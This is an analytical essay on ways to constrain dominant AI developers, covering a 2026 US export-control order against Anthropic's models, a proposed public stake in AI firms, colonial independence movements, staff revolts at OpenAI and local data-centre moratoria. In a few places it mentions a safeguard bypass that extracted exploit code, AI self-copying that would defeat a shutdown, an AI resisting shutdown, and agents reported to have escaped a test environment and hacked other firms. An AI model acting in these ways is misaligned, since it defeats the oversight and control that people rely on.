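Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, which share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so the company gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. It offered Fable 5 to the public with extra protection, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like preparation for a cyberattack.

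Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors and suppliers, found a way round some of these safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the Trump administration.

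Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 pm on 12 June. From then on it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. A better sign-up form would not have helped much because, as the R Street Institute, a think tank, points out, people can easily disguise their location, and an American user could pass the model's answers to a foreigner.

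Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied within hours. The letter took effect immediately, and Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* notes that violations carry criminal and civil penalties. American courts could reach the company's executives, offices and bank accounts. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company had also filed confidentially for a stock market listing that month, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Defying a national security order would have made it harder to attract shareholders.

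### The legal power behind the letter

The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Officials can send one without publishing a draft rule or waiting for comments. They had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, S&P Global (2026) reports.

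The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a 2018 statute that lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep exports away from foreign military intelligence services. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the second ground odd, because the regulation covers specific countries, such as Russia and China, while the order covered foreigners from all countries.

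It is also doubtful that using Fable 5 counts as an export. A customer abroad gets answers from Anthropic's servers but never receives the model weights. The rules do treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, but the department had long regarded cloud computing as a service outside them. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to cover foreign remote access, which suggests many of its members thought existing law did not.

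The government could argue that access to a model is nearly as good as having it, because a rival can ask it a huge number of questions and train another model on the answers, a method known as distillation. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) suggests the government could also argue that some of the model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. He thinks the order had a plausible legal basis. Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts had little time to settle the question.

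### What the government wanted fixed

The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said it made a cyberweapon usable. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and acted only when the company refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) claims that the bypass was narrow and exposed only minor, already known flaws.

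Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. It reported that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but anyone with Amazon's report could check it, because other people can use those models.

When a member of Congress asked Kessler whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the original safeguards justified a worldwide shutdown. Kessler may have had other evidence, but the letter gave Anthropic no details of the concern.

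On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a group of listed organisations use Mythos 5 again, and extended this to their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that every organisation on the list was American. The European Union had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos and lost it within days of Anthropic's offer. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

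By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, although it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government expanded early access to powerful new models, staff to help test them, and computing power for government research. Not all of this resulted from the order, because some of it continued work the two had been doing for nearly two years. Lutnick wrote that his department had been making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

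The order probably affected other developers too. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew about the "tools at our disposal" if they did not take part, which makes the scheme much less voluntary. Later in June, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to trusted partners, reportedly at the government's request.

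William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, doubts that such restrictions work for long. In *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, he writes that strict controls on night-vision equipment, satellites and encryption pushed buyers towards other suppliers and encouraged other countries to develop their own. But he thinks loose controls let dangerous technology reach China and Russia, and he sees no clearly better choice. The Fable order gave foreign customers a good reason to prefer open-weight models, because no government can shut them off by sending an order to the developer.

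### The Pentagon's blacklist

Many people suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic, because the two had been in a public dispute since the winter. The Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to allow their models to be used for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance within the United States. In February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models. In early March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had never before given to an American company.

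The designation required the military to stop using Claude and barred defence contractors from using it in their government work. Anthropic could therefore lose more than the Pentagon's own business, because a contractor may find it easier to drop Claude altogether than to keep it out of some projects. The laws behind such designations are mainly meant for suppliers whose products might let an enemy spy on or sabotage American systems, whereas Anthropic had openly refused to allow two uses of its product. The Pentagon could have bought from another company without calling Anthropic a security risk.

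Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. A federal district court in California granted a preliminary injunction, which suspends a decision while the case continues, but the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused a separate request to block it. The designation therefore remained partly in force, according to *The API Shutdown Was the Admission* in the newsletter aidatumpoint. The dispute was still going on in early July. By then Anthropic's engineers were reportedly helping the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against foreign adversaries, as Chatham House notes. It is hard to believe that officials who wanted this help also saw the company as a serious security risk.

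The administration turned the dispute into a general policy on 5 June, when it issued a national security directive ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. The Fable order followed a week later, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

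These facts make it reasonable to suspect that the government was punishing Anthropic, but they don't prove it. The government acted after a real report from a company with a large stake in Anthropic's success, and it lifted the controls within three weeks, after a technical fix. Officials who mainly wanted to hurt Anthropic could have kept the controls longer. Anthropic had also spent months warning people about what Mythos could do. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn, said a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

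Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy in the same administration, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or an extreme form of caution. That uncertainty is itself harmful, because developers who can't tell whether the government is responding to a dangerous model or a political quarrel have a reason to avoid political disputes with the government as well as dangerous models.

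### Ant Group and Alibaba

China's government has gone much further in disciplining technology companies. Jack Ma founded the online shopping company Alibaba and controlled Ant Group, which ran the payment service Alipay. Alibaba owned about a third of Ant. In November 2020 Ant was about to sell roughly $34 billion of shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong. The listing would have been the largest in stock market history and would have valued Ant at more than $300 billion.

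On 24 October Ma said in a speech in Shanghai that China's regulators were holding back innovation and that its banks thought like pawnshops. Officials from four agencies summoned him and two of Ant's executives on 2 November, and regulators published draft rules on online lending the same day. The Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's listing on 3 November, two days before trading was due to start.

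Regulators had a good reason to worry about Ant. It had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan (about $250 billion) of consumer loans, but banks and other investors had put up about 98% of the money. Ant earned fees, while others would take most of the losses if borrowers stopped paying. Under the draft rules, a company like Ant would have to supply at least 30% of the money for loans made jointly with banks. But officials had known about the problem for some time and stopped the listing only after the speech. The Fable order leaves a similar doubt about whether officials were acting on a real risk or a grievance.

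China's competition authority began investigating in December 2020 whether Alibaba forced merchants to sell only on its sites. Less than four months later, it fined the company 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion), or 4% of its domestic sales in 2019. The American case against Google's search business, by contrast, took almost five years to reach a decision on remedies.

Investors reacted to far more than the fine. Alibaba's market value fell from more than $800 billion in October 2020 to less than $200 billion two years later. Covid lockdowns, a weak economy, stronger rivals and the threat of removal from American stock exchanges also contributed, so nobody can say how much of the fall the government caused. Ant never completed its listing. When it bought back some of its shares in 2023, it valued itself at about $79 billion, roughly three-quarters below its 2020 valuation.

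The government also changed how the companies behaved. Alibaba stopped demanding exclusivity from merchants, which probably helped them and smaller shopping sites. It also pledged 100 billion yuan to the government's campaign against inequality. Ant reorganised itself under the central bank's supervision. Ma made few public appearances for a time, and in January 2023 he gave up control of Ant, with his share of the votes falling from more than 50% to about 6%. But other Chinese executives had also seen that a critical speech could be followed by government action against the speaker's companies.

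Anthropic fared much better after its three-week confrontation with the government. When it listed in November 2026, it was worth a little over $1 trillion, more than before the order. American investors may have treated the episode as a brief dispute because Anthropic could sue, criticise the government in public and keep its founders in control. Ma had much less protection of that kind.

### The Sanders proposal

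The Chinese government can also influence technology companies without owning much of them. It takes small stakes, often of about 1%, that come with a board seat or a veto over some decisions. In 2023 a state-backed fund bought such a stake in an Alibaba media subsidiary.

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a far larger stake in June 2026, though his plan has not become law. The public would own 50% of the leading AI companies through a transfer of shares, which would come with voting rights and board seats. If a company with 100 shares issued 100 new ones to a public fund, it would still have the same chips, models and customers, but each original share would represent half as much of the company as before. At Anthropic's price in November, a 50% stake in that company would have been worth about $500 billion.

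If the public's votes matched its shares, its representatives could block any decision that needed a majority. To pass one, they would need very little support from other shareholders. Board seats would also let them see the company's plans before it acted, which regulators usually can't do.

The law professor Ilya Somin objects that the plan would violate the Takings Clause of the US Constitution, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without fair compensation. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that a federal programme was a taking because it required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop to keep prices up, even though they kept a claim to some of the proceeds. Shares are also property, so the ruling supports his objection. Compensation at the market price would remove the objection, but the government would have to pay $500 billion for Anthropic alone.

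Supporters of public ownership could reply that Congress would be collecting a tax, payable in shares, and courts do not usually treat taxes as takings. However, a one-off levy of half the shares in a few companies would look to many judges like a seizure. Supporters also argue that AI companies trained their models on text written by millions of people and built on research that taxpayers funded. That is a reasonable case for sharing the profits, but it doesn't address whether the levy is constitutional.

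Sacks objects instead that the plan would fuse corporate and state power. This is a serious problem, and compensation would not solve it. A government that owned half of the leading developers would also be their regulator and one of their largest customers. It would lose money whenever it delayed one of their models for safety reasons, and officials could use their board seats to get access to systems that a private company might refuse to provide.

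A supporter might answer that the government already has this power in a less visible form, since it shut down Fable 5 without owning any shares, and that board votes at least leave a record. In August 2025 the Trump administration acquired about 10% of the chip maker Intel, although it took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters.

The Intel deal suggests a compromise in which the public stake pays dividends but carries no votes. This would answer most of Sacks's objection and spread the gains from AI more widely, but it would do almost nothing to constrain the companies. The government could also misuse a stake big enough to control a dominant developer, so the plan's supporters have to decide whether they mainly want the money or the control.

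### The White House accord

The administration preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

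An outside auditor could still be useful, because outsiders currently know little about what happens inside these companies. A listed company that lied about following the accord might also face shareholder lawsuits or FTC action. But a company could probably leave the accord openly without breaking any law. It would be most tempted to do so when a rival was about to overtake it, which is when a limit would be most useful.

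Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026) reported that on 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton's appointment did not make the companies' promises enforceable. The companies may keep their promises anyway, partly because they remember what the Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June. The accord would then depend heavily on a power that officials can use without giving reasons, and a company might worry more about pleasing the president than about passing the audit.

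### Limits of a government order

Government orders are much faster than antitrust cases. The Fable order took effect in hours and produced a technical change in less than three weeks. It worked because Anthropic's staff and headquarters were in the United States and the company controlled access to the model. The same order would have had no effect on a developer in China or on an open-weight model already in circulation.

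The order also prohibited much less than the worldwide shutdown suggests. Anthropic kept the weights, and its American employees could legally go on using both models. Chatham House points out that restricting a model around the time of its release does not slow the development of the next one. An order to stop training would go further, but to enforce it, inspectors would need to know what the company was running in its data centres.

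The shutdown also relied on people at Anthropic being able to turn the models off. If an AI system acting on its own had copied itself to computers outside the company's control, they might have been unable to carry out the letter even if they fully agreed with it.

This power may also weaken as governments come to depend on the companies. Rozenshtein thinks the government wanted a quick settlement in June partly because a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. A government that ran its tax collection, hospitals and cyber defences on one company's model would find it much harder to switch that model off, even for a good reason.

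Congress could reduce the risk of abuse by passing a law that sets one published standard for every developer, requires officials to explain their decisions in writing, and gives companies a quick hearing before a judge. These requirements would probably delay an order by days or weeks, but in an emergency the government could act first and hold the hearing soon afterwards. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with outside assessment and protection against political favouritism.

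Even with a better procedure, a government that took over the leading AI developers could keep all of their power, as the British Crown did with the East India Company's. A private company is a weak and unelected check on a government, but Anthropic could turn down the Pentagon's terms, which a developer that answered to the Pentagon could not have done.

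## Colonial rule, strikes and the withdrawal of cooperation

Soldiers, clerks, taxpayers and customers can refuse to cooperate with a powerful organisation, much as Anthropic refused the Pentagon. Such refusals helped end colonial rule in Asia and Africa. In November 2023, the mere threat of a refusal by OpenAI's staff was enough to reverse a decision by the company's board within five days.

### Why rulers need the ruled

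The classic statement of the idea is the *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, which La Boétie wrote in about 1548 as a French student and Harry Kurz translated in 1942. The *Discourse* asks why millions of people obey one man who has only two eyes and two hands, like everyone else. La Boétie's answer is that the people themselves serve as the ruler's spies, soldiers and tax collectors. He concludes that they don't need to attack a tyrant, telling them to "resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed."

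La Boétie also saw why this rarely happens. People born under a tyrant get used to him, and many profit from him. He reckoned that five or six men have the ruler's ear, six hundred profit under those six, and six thousand hold offices under the six hundred. In total, almost as many people may gain from the tyranny as would prefer to be free.

Two centuries later, the Scottish philosopher David Hume made the narrower claim in *Of the First Principles of Government* that an emperor might drive unarmed subjects like animals but had to persuade his own guards. Hume thought fear could not be the foundation of a government, because one man can physically hurt very few people. Anyone who fears him fears the others who would carry out his orders. A soldier may obey mainly because he expects the other soldiers to obey, so obedience can seem secure for years and then collapse in a few days.

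The American political scientist Gene Sharp turned these observations into a theory of how to bring governments down. In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, Sharp (1990) lists six sources of a ruler's power. The table applies his list to an ordinary government.

| Source of power | Who supplies it | What stops if they refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Subjects who accept the ruler's right to command | Obedience without threats |
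| Human resources | Workers, officials and recruits | Production and daily administration |
| Skills and knowledge | Engineers, lawyers, experienced administrators | Work that new recruits cannot do |
| Habits and shared beliefs | Families, schools, religious bodies, the press | Obedience that nobody has to order |
| Material resources | Taxpayers, traders, transport workers | Revenue and supplies |
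| Sanctions | Police, judges and soldiers | Punishment of everyone else who refuses |

Police and soldiers matter most in the short run, because a government can survive a tax strike as long as someone will arrest the strikers. Sharp argues that a refusal to cooperate has to be widespread and continue despite punishment. It also usually has to involve organised groups, such as unions, churches or town councils, because a ruler can deal with isolated individuals one by one.

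Martin (1989), in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, objects that this picture fits an obvious tyrant much better than it fits capitalism or a bureaucracy. Factory workers could all walk out and start their own factory, but the owner would keep the building, the police would protect it, and the company could usually hire other people. The workers also live on the company's wages, so they are not simply its victims. Martin still thinks Sharp's theory is more useful to activists than its academic rivals. His objection suggests that the power of a refusal depends largely on how hard the people refusing are to replace, which is why automation could weaken it.

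### India

Britain ruled India with very few British people. In 1931 the country had about 350 million inhabitants, including those of the princely states, of whom only about 160,000, or one in 2,200, were European. The Indian Civil Service, which ran the administration, had little more than 1,000 senior officers. Britain kept around 60,000 of its own soldiers in India, one for every 6,000 people. Indians did nearly all the other work, serving as clerks, constables and railwaymen and making up most of the army.

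Mohandas Gandhi built his campaigns on this dependence. From 1920 his supporters left government schools and law courts and boycotted British cloth. He called the campaign off in February 1922 because a crowd had burned a police station and killed 22 policemen. In 1930 he walked to the coast to make salt in defiance of the government's monopoly, and the authorities jailed at least 60,000 people in the campaign that followed. Britain made concessions slowly. From 1937 elected Indian ministers ran the provinces, but Britain kept control of the army, foreign policy and the central government's money.

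The largest test came in August 1942, when Gandhi's Congress party told Britain to leave at once. The government arrested the party's leaders within hours. Crowds tore up railway lines and cut telegraph wires, and the government used more than 50 battalions of troops against them. It had arrested over 90,000 people by the end of 1943. Most of the rising was over within weeks, because the police and the army largely kept obeying orders. Meanwhile, so many Indians volunteered for the army that it grew to more than two million by 1945.

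Britain won the Second World War but came out of it much less able to keep India. India had been in debt to Britain before 1939, but Britain agreed to pay for Indian troops who fought abroad, and by the end of the war it owed India about £1.3 billion. Britain also depended on an American loan, and American leaders had pressed it since 1942 to promise Indians self-government. In February 1946 sailors of the Royal Indian Navy mutinied over food, pay and racist treatment, and the mutiny spread to about 20,000 men. That year the viceroy warned London that his administration could not hold the country beyond early 1948. Britain left on 15 August 1947, and the partition of the country into India and Pakistan led to violence that killed perhaps a million people.

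Congress's campaigns probably could not have forced Britain out by themselves, since they failed to do so in 1942. But they made it doubtful that Indian soldiers and officials would keep obeying, and after 1945 Britain couldn't afford to replace them.

### Algeria

France had far more of its own people in Algeria. About a million European settlers lived there in 1954 alongside 8.5 million Muslims. The law treated northern Algeria as part of France, and the settlers had seats in the French parliament. They ran the farms, the civil service and the police, so France needed less cooperation from the people it ruled.

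But the two world wars had weakened French authority. Algerians fought for France in both, and Germany's victory in 1940 showed that France could lose. When nationalists marched in the town of Sétif on the day Germany surrendered in 1945, the police opened fire. Rioters killed about 100 Europeans, and French forces killed thousands of Muslims in reprisal. The National Liberation Front (FLN) began an armed revolt in November 1954.

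France raised its forces in Algeria from about 50,000 to more than 400,000, about one soldier for every 20 Muslims. In January 1957 the FLN called an eight-day general strike in Algiers to coincide with a United Nations debate. Paratroopers forced the shops open and drove workers to their jobs in lorries. They then destroyed the FLN's network in the city, using torture on a large scale. Tens of thousands of Algerian Muslims served with the French, and the army moved about two million villagers into camps. By 1960 the FLN had little chance of winning militarily.

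France lost Algeria mainly because French people stopped supporting the war. More than a million conscripts served there and about 25,000 French soldiers died, along with several hundred thousand Algerians by most historians' estimates. The war brought down France's constitution in 1958 and put France at odds with much of the United Nations, and the American government wanted the war to end. In April 1961 four generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from negotiating. De Gaulle broadcast an order to the troops not to obey them. Many conscripts heard it on their transistor radios and stayed in barracks, and the coup collapsed in four days. In 1962, 90% of French voters approved the settlement, and Algeria became independent that July.

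Sharp's theory fits both cases, but different people withdrew their cooperation. Indians could make British rule impossible because Britain relied on them. A strike by Algerians could not stop the French army, which came from outside Algeria, because France relied on French conscripts and voters.

### How often campaigns succeed

Two cases are too few to show how often refusal works, but *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. A campaign counted as a success if it reached its stated goal within about two years of ending and had clearly contributed to the result. About a third of the campaigns were mainly nonviolent, and 53% of these succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

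Stephan and Chenoweth offer two explanations. More people will join a campaign that doesn't ask them to fight, and a large crowd is more likely to include relatives and friends of the soldiers facing it. A government can also justify shooting at armed rebels more easily than at unarmed marchers, so it may lose supporters at home and abroad if it uses violence against a peaceful movement.

Success has since become rarer. In a 2020 article in the *Journal of Democracy*, Chenoweth reported that 65% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 1990s but fewer than 34% after 2010. Violent campaigns did even worse after 2010, with about 8% succeeding. Chenoweth suggested that governments had learned to divide and infiltrate movements, that the movements had become smaller, and that they relied too much on street marches, which, unlike strikes, don't withhold anything a ruler needs.

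The original comparison also has serious problems. People may choose peaceful methods where the government is already weak or restrained, in which case that weakness explains part of the gap. Peaceful movements that police crush in their first week may leave few records, which would inflate the success rate. *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak, 2023) re-examined the evidence, and its title refers to the habit of searching only where the light is good. Some campaigns are also hard to classify. The Indian campaign of 1942 began with a peaceful call for the British to leave and turned into attacks on railways, so calling it simply violent or nonviolent would mislead.

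In April 2026 the political scientists Crabtree and Holbein claimed in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* that Chenoweth and Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) misreported some results in ways that favoured nonviolence. A second version of their critique, *Is Peaceful Resistance Really Better?*, adds that the book's findings do not survive modest and reasonable changes to the statistical model. Also in April, a two-page erratum and 13 pages of corrected tables appeared on the book's web page, which still describes nonviolent campaigns as more than twice as effective as violent ones. It seems safe to say that unarmed movements have often beaten governments, but it is much less certain whether they would have done worse with weapons.

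### How often the weaker side wins

Armed resistance by a much weaker side works more often than that side's size would suggest. The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft studied 197 conflicts between 1800 and 1998 in which one side was at least roughly ten times stronger, measured by population and armed forces. The weaker side won nearly a third of them, according to an article from the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences. The French Ministry of Defence's summary of his later book, *How the Weak Win Wars* (2013), gives the figures by half-century.

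| Period | Conflicts | Won by the weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 51.2% |

Andrew Mack had argued earlier that strong states lose small wars because they have less at stake, so their voters or elites lose patience first. Arreguín-Toft (2001) argues that the two sides' strategies predict the result better. The stronger side usually wins when both fight in the same way, for instance with regular armies in open battle. If the weaker side answers a regular army with guerrilla warfare, the war drags on and the stronger side more often gives up. He found that weak sides won about 63% of the wars in which the strategies differed and about 24% of those in which they matched.

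These numbers are rough. The last period has 43 wars, so chance alone could move its figure by about 15 percentage points either way. Measuring strength by population and army size leaves out foreign help, such as the Soviet and Chinese weapons North Vietnam used against the United States. Giving each side one strategy for a whole war hides changes in strategy during the war. The data also leave out peoples who surrendered without a fight, which exaggerates how often the weaker side avoids defeat.

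Most of these victories came when the stronger side chose to stop fighting. France, for example, could lose Algeria and still survive as a country. A company facing the loss of its main business, or an AI system facing shutdown, would have nothing to fall back on and might resist much longer.

### OpenAI's staff against its board

An AI company depends on other people's consent, as colonial governments did, although it has no subjects. It needs researchers to train the next model, customers to pay, and communities to accept its data centres. Of these groups, researchers have so far shown the most power.

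In 2023 OpenAI was controlled by a non-profit board whose first duty was to the organisation's mission rather than to investors. On Friday 17 November four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and to any colleague who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier.

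Altman got his job back late on Tuesday, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The directors had the legal right to keep him out, but they would have been running a company with almost no staff. OpenAI's employees had advantages that few strikers have. The company could not replace them quickly, nearly all of them acted together, and Microsoft's offer meant they would lose little by leaving. Many also had money at stake, because a planned sale of employee shares at a valuation of about $86 billion depended on the company's survival.

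The episode is strong evidence that researchers can overrule the people who legally control an AI developer. However, they used this power to protect the chief executive from the only body that could dismiss him for the sake of the company's mission. The board may have been wrong. A law firm's review concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown of trust, not concern about the safety of OpenAI's products, had led to the dismissal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety procedures. The staff signed before they knew much about either side's case.

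La Boétie's chain of people who profit from a ruler's power describes OpenAI's position fairly well. Employees who own shares lose money when their company slows down. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements also threatened departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the threat after journalists revealed it.

### What employees have won from their companies

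Staff have sometimes used the same power against management. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. But in 2024 it dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and in February 2025 it dropped the weapons promise.

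Nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter headed "We Will Not Be Divided" when the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in early 2026, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They urged their employers to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. Both companies were reportedly negotiating at the time to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, and OpenAI soon signed a deal.

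A larger group signed "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 statement on slowing the automation of AI research. It had 1,134 signatories on its first day, 28 July (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by early August. The signatories asked for help building tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026), and wanted the ability to slow down if it ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

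The employees who signed the open letter were not withdrawing cooperation. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed, and OpenAI issued a supportive statement, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. A request that employers also endorse puts pressure on the government but very little on the employers. The letter probably made the idea of a slowdown more respectable, and Amodei's essay followed six weeks later, but no company promised to stop anything because of it. OpenAI did pause some training that summer. Altman attributed this to a security breach in which the company's own AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other firms, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

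A strike at one AI company would mostly help its rivals, so employees face the same competitive pressure against slowing down alone that companies do. A simultaneous strike at several companies would avoid this problem, and American antitrust law largely exempts unions that act over pay and working conditions. But few AI researchers belong to a union, and it is unclear whether the exemption would cover a strike over the speed of research.

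### Customers who can leave

Users can withdraw their cooperation from an AI company more easily than staff can, because most can switch to another chatbot in minutes. After OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal at the end of February 2026, many people deleted ChatGPT, and Claude became the top free app in Apple's US App Store. OpenAI kept the contract but within days amended its wording to add clearer limits on domestic surveillance. Staff and outside experts were also criticising the deal, so it is hard to say how much users contributed to the change.

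Business customers have more money to withdraw. Menlo Ventures estimated that OpenAI's share of company spending on access to language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 25% in mid-2025, while Anthropic's rose to 32%. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so its figures should be read with some caution. Most of these customers were presumably looking for a better model rather than protesting, but the threat of losing them constrains a developer whatever their motives.

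A company takes longer to leave a developer once it has built its software around that developer's model and trained its staff to use it. Customers who do leave usually go to another developer, which limits one firm's power but adds to its rival's. To constrain the leading developers as a group, customers would have to run open-weight models on their own machines or do without AI, and few have shown any wish to give it up.

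### Towns and states that refuse data centres

Local people have land with permission to build and a connection to the grid, which AI companies cannot easily obtain elsewhere all at once. Refusals to host data centres are spreading. New York began a year-long halt on new ones in July 2026, and that month Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, described the push for a moratorium as going mainstream among House Democrats.

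Texas was a more surprising case because its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had called it the centre of American AI less than a year earlier. On 3 August 2026 he ordered an audit of every data centre applying to join the state's main grid, as Cobler reported in *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them* (2026). The grid operator, ERCOT, could not connect new data centres until the audit was complete. Owners had to disclose who controlled each project, how it would get power and water, and what public money it received. Large users had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and data centres made up about 90% of the requests, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026).

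The order quickly gave the state more leverage over the developers. Regulators had earlier asked 377 data centre companies about their water and power use, and only 28 replied, Jacobs writes in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. After 3 August, companies that did not answer could not connect to the grid. ERCOT also postponed the study that would have divided capacity among the first group of projects.

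The pause restricted construction less than the headlines suggested, and the state's agriculture commissioner called the order "all hat and no cattle". More than 1,800 projects were in the queue, but KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that only about 300 large data centres faced delay. The order did not apply to areas outside ERCOT's territory, such as El Paso, or to sites that generate their own electricity. A developer could therefore avoid it by installing gas turbines, and IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* notes that this was already bringing generators close to rural communities.

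Sharp's point about organised groups applies to towns as much as to workers, since a refusal by one town usually moves the building somewhere else. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large data centre project linked to Amazon, and the developer carried on with plans for the same site outside the city's limits.

Even a joint refusal by many states might not weaken the leading companies relative to their competitors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already run data centres and can pay for private power stations. A smaller developer still waiting for its first connection would lose more from the same delay.

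## Displacement by rival firms and new technology

Competitors have surely displaced more dominant companies than courts, governments and strikers have. This doesn't require anyone to plan it or win a lawsuit, but because nobody controls it, it may come too late or replace one dominant company with another.

### How long companies and empires last

Most listed companies do not last long. In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) examined more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. They measured a company's lifespan from when it first reported sales to a financial database until it stopped. Half of the companies had typically stopped reporting within about ten years, with estimates from 7 to 12 years depending on the method.

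A company's age made little difference to its risk, a pattern statisticians call a constant hazard. With a half-life of ten years, 50 of 100 companies remain after ten years, 25 after twenty and about 12 after thirty. A company that has lasted fifty years has about the same chance of lasting another ten as one that listed five years ago. An AI company facing this average risk would have about a 71% chance of still existing in five years.

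However, this is a poor estimate of how long a dominant position lasts. Mergers and acquisitions account for 45% of the deaths, while bankruptcies and liquidations account for only 8%. When a large company buys a rival, the study records a death, but the buyer may be more dominant than before. A company can also lose its dominant position and continue reporting sales for decades.

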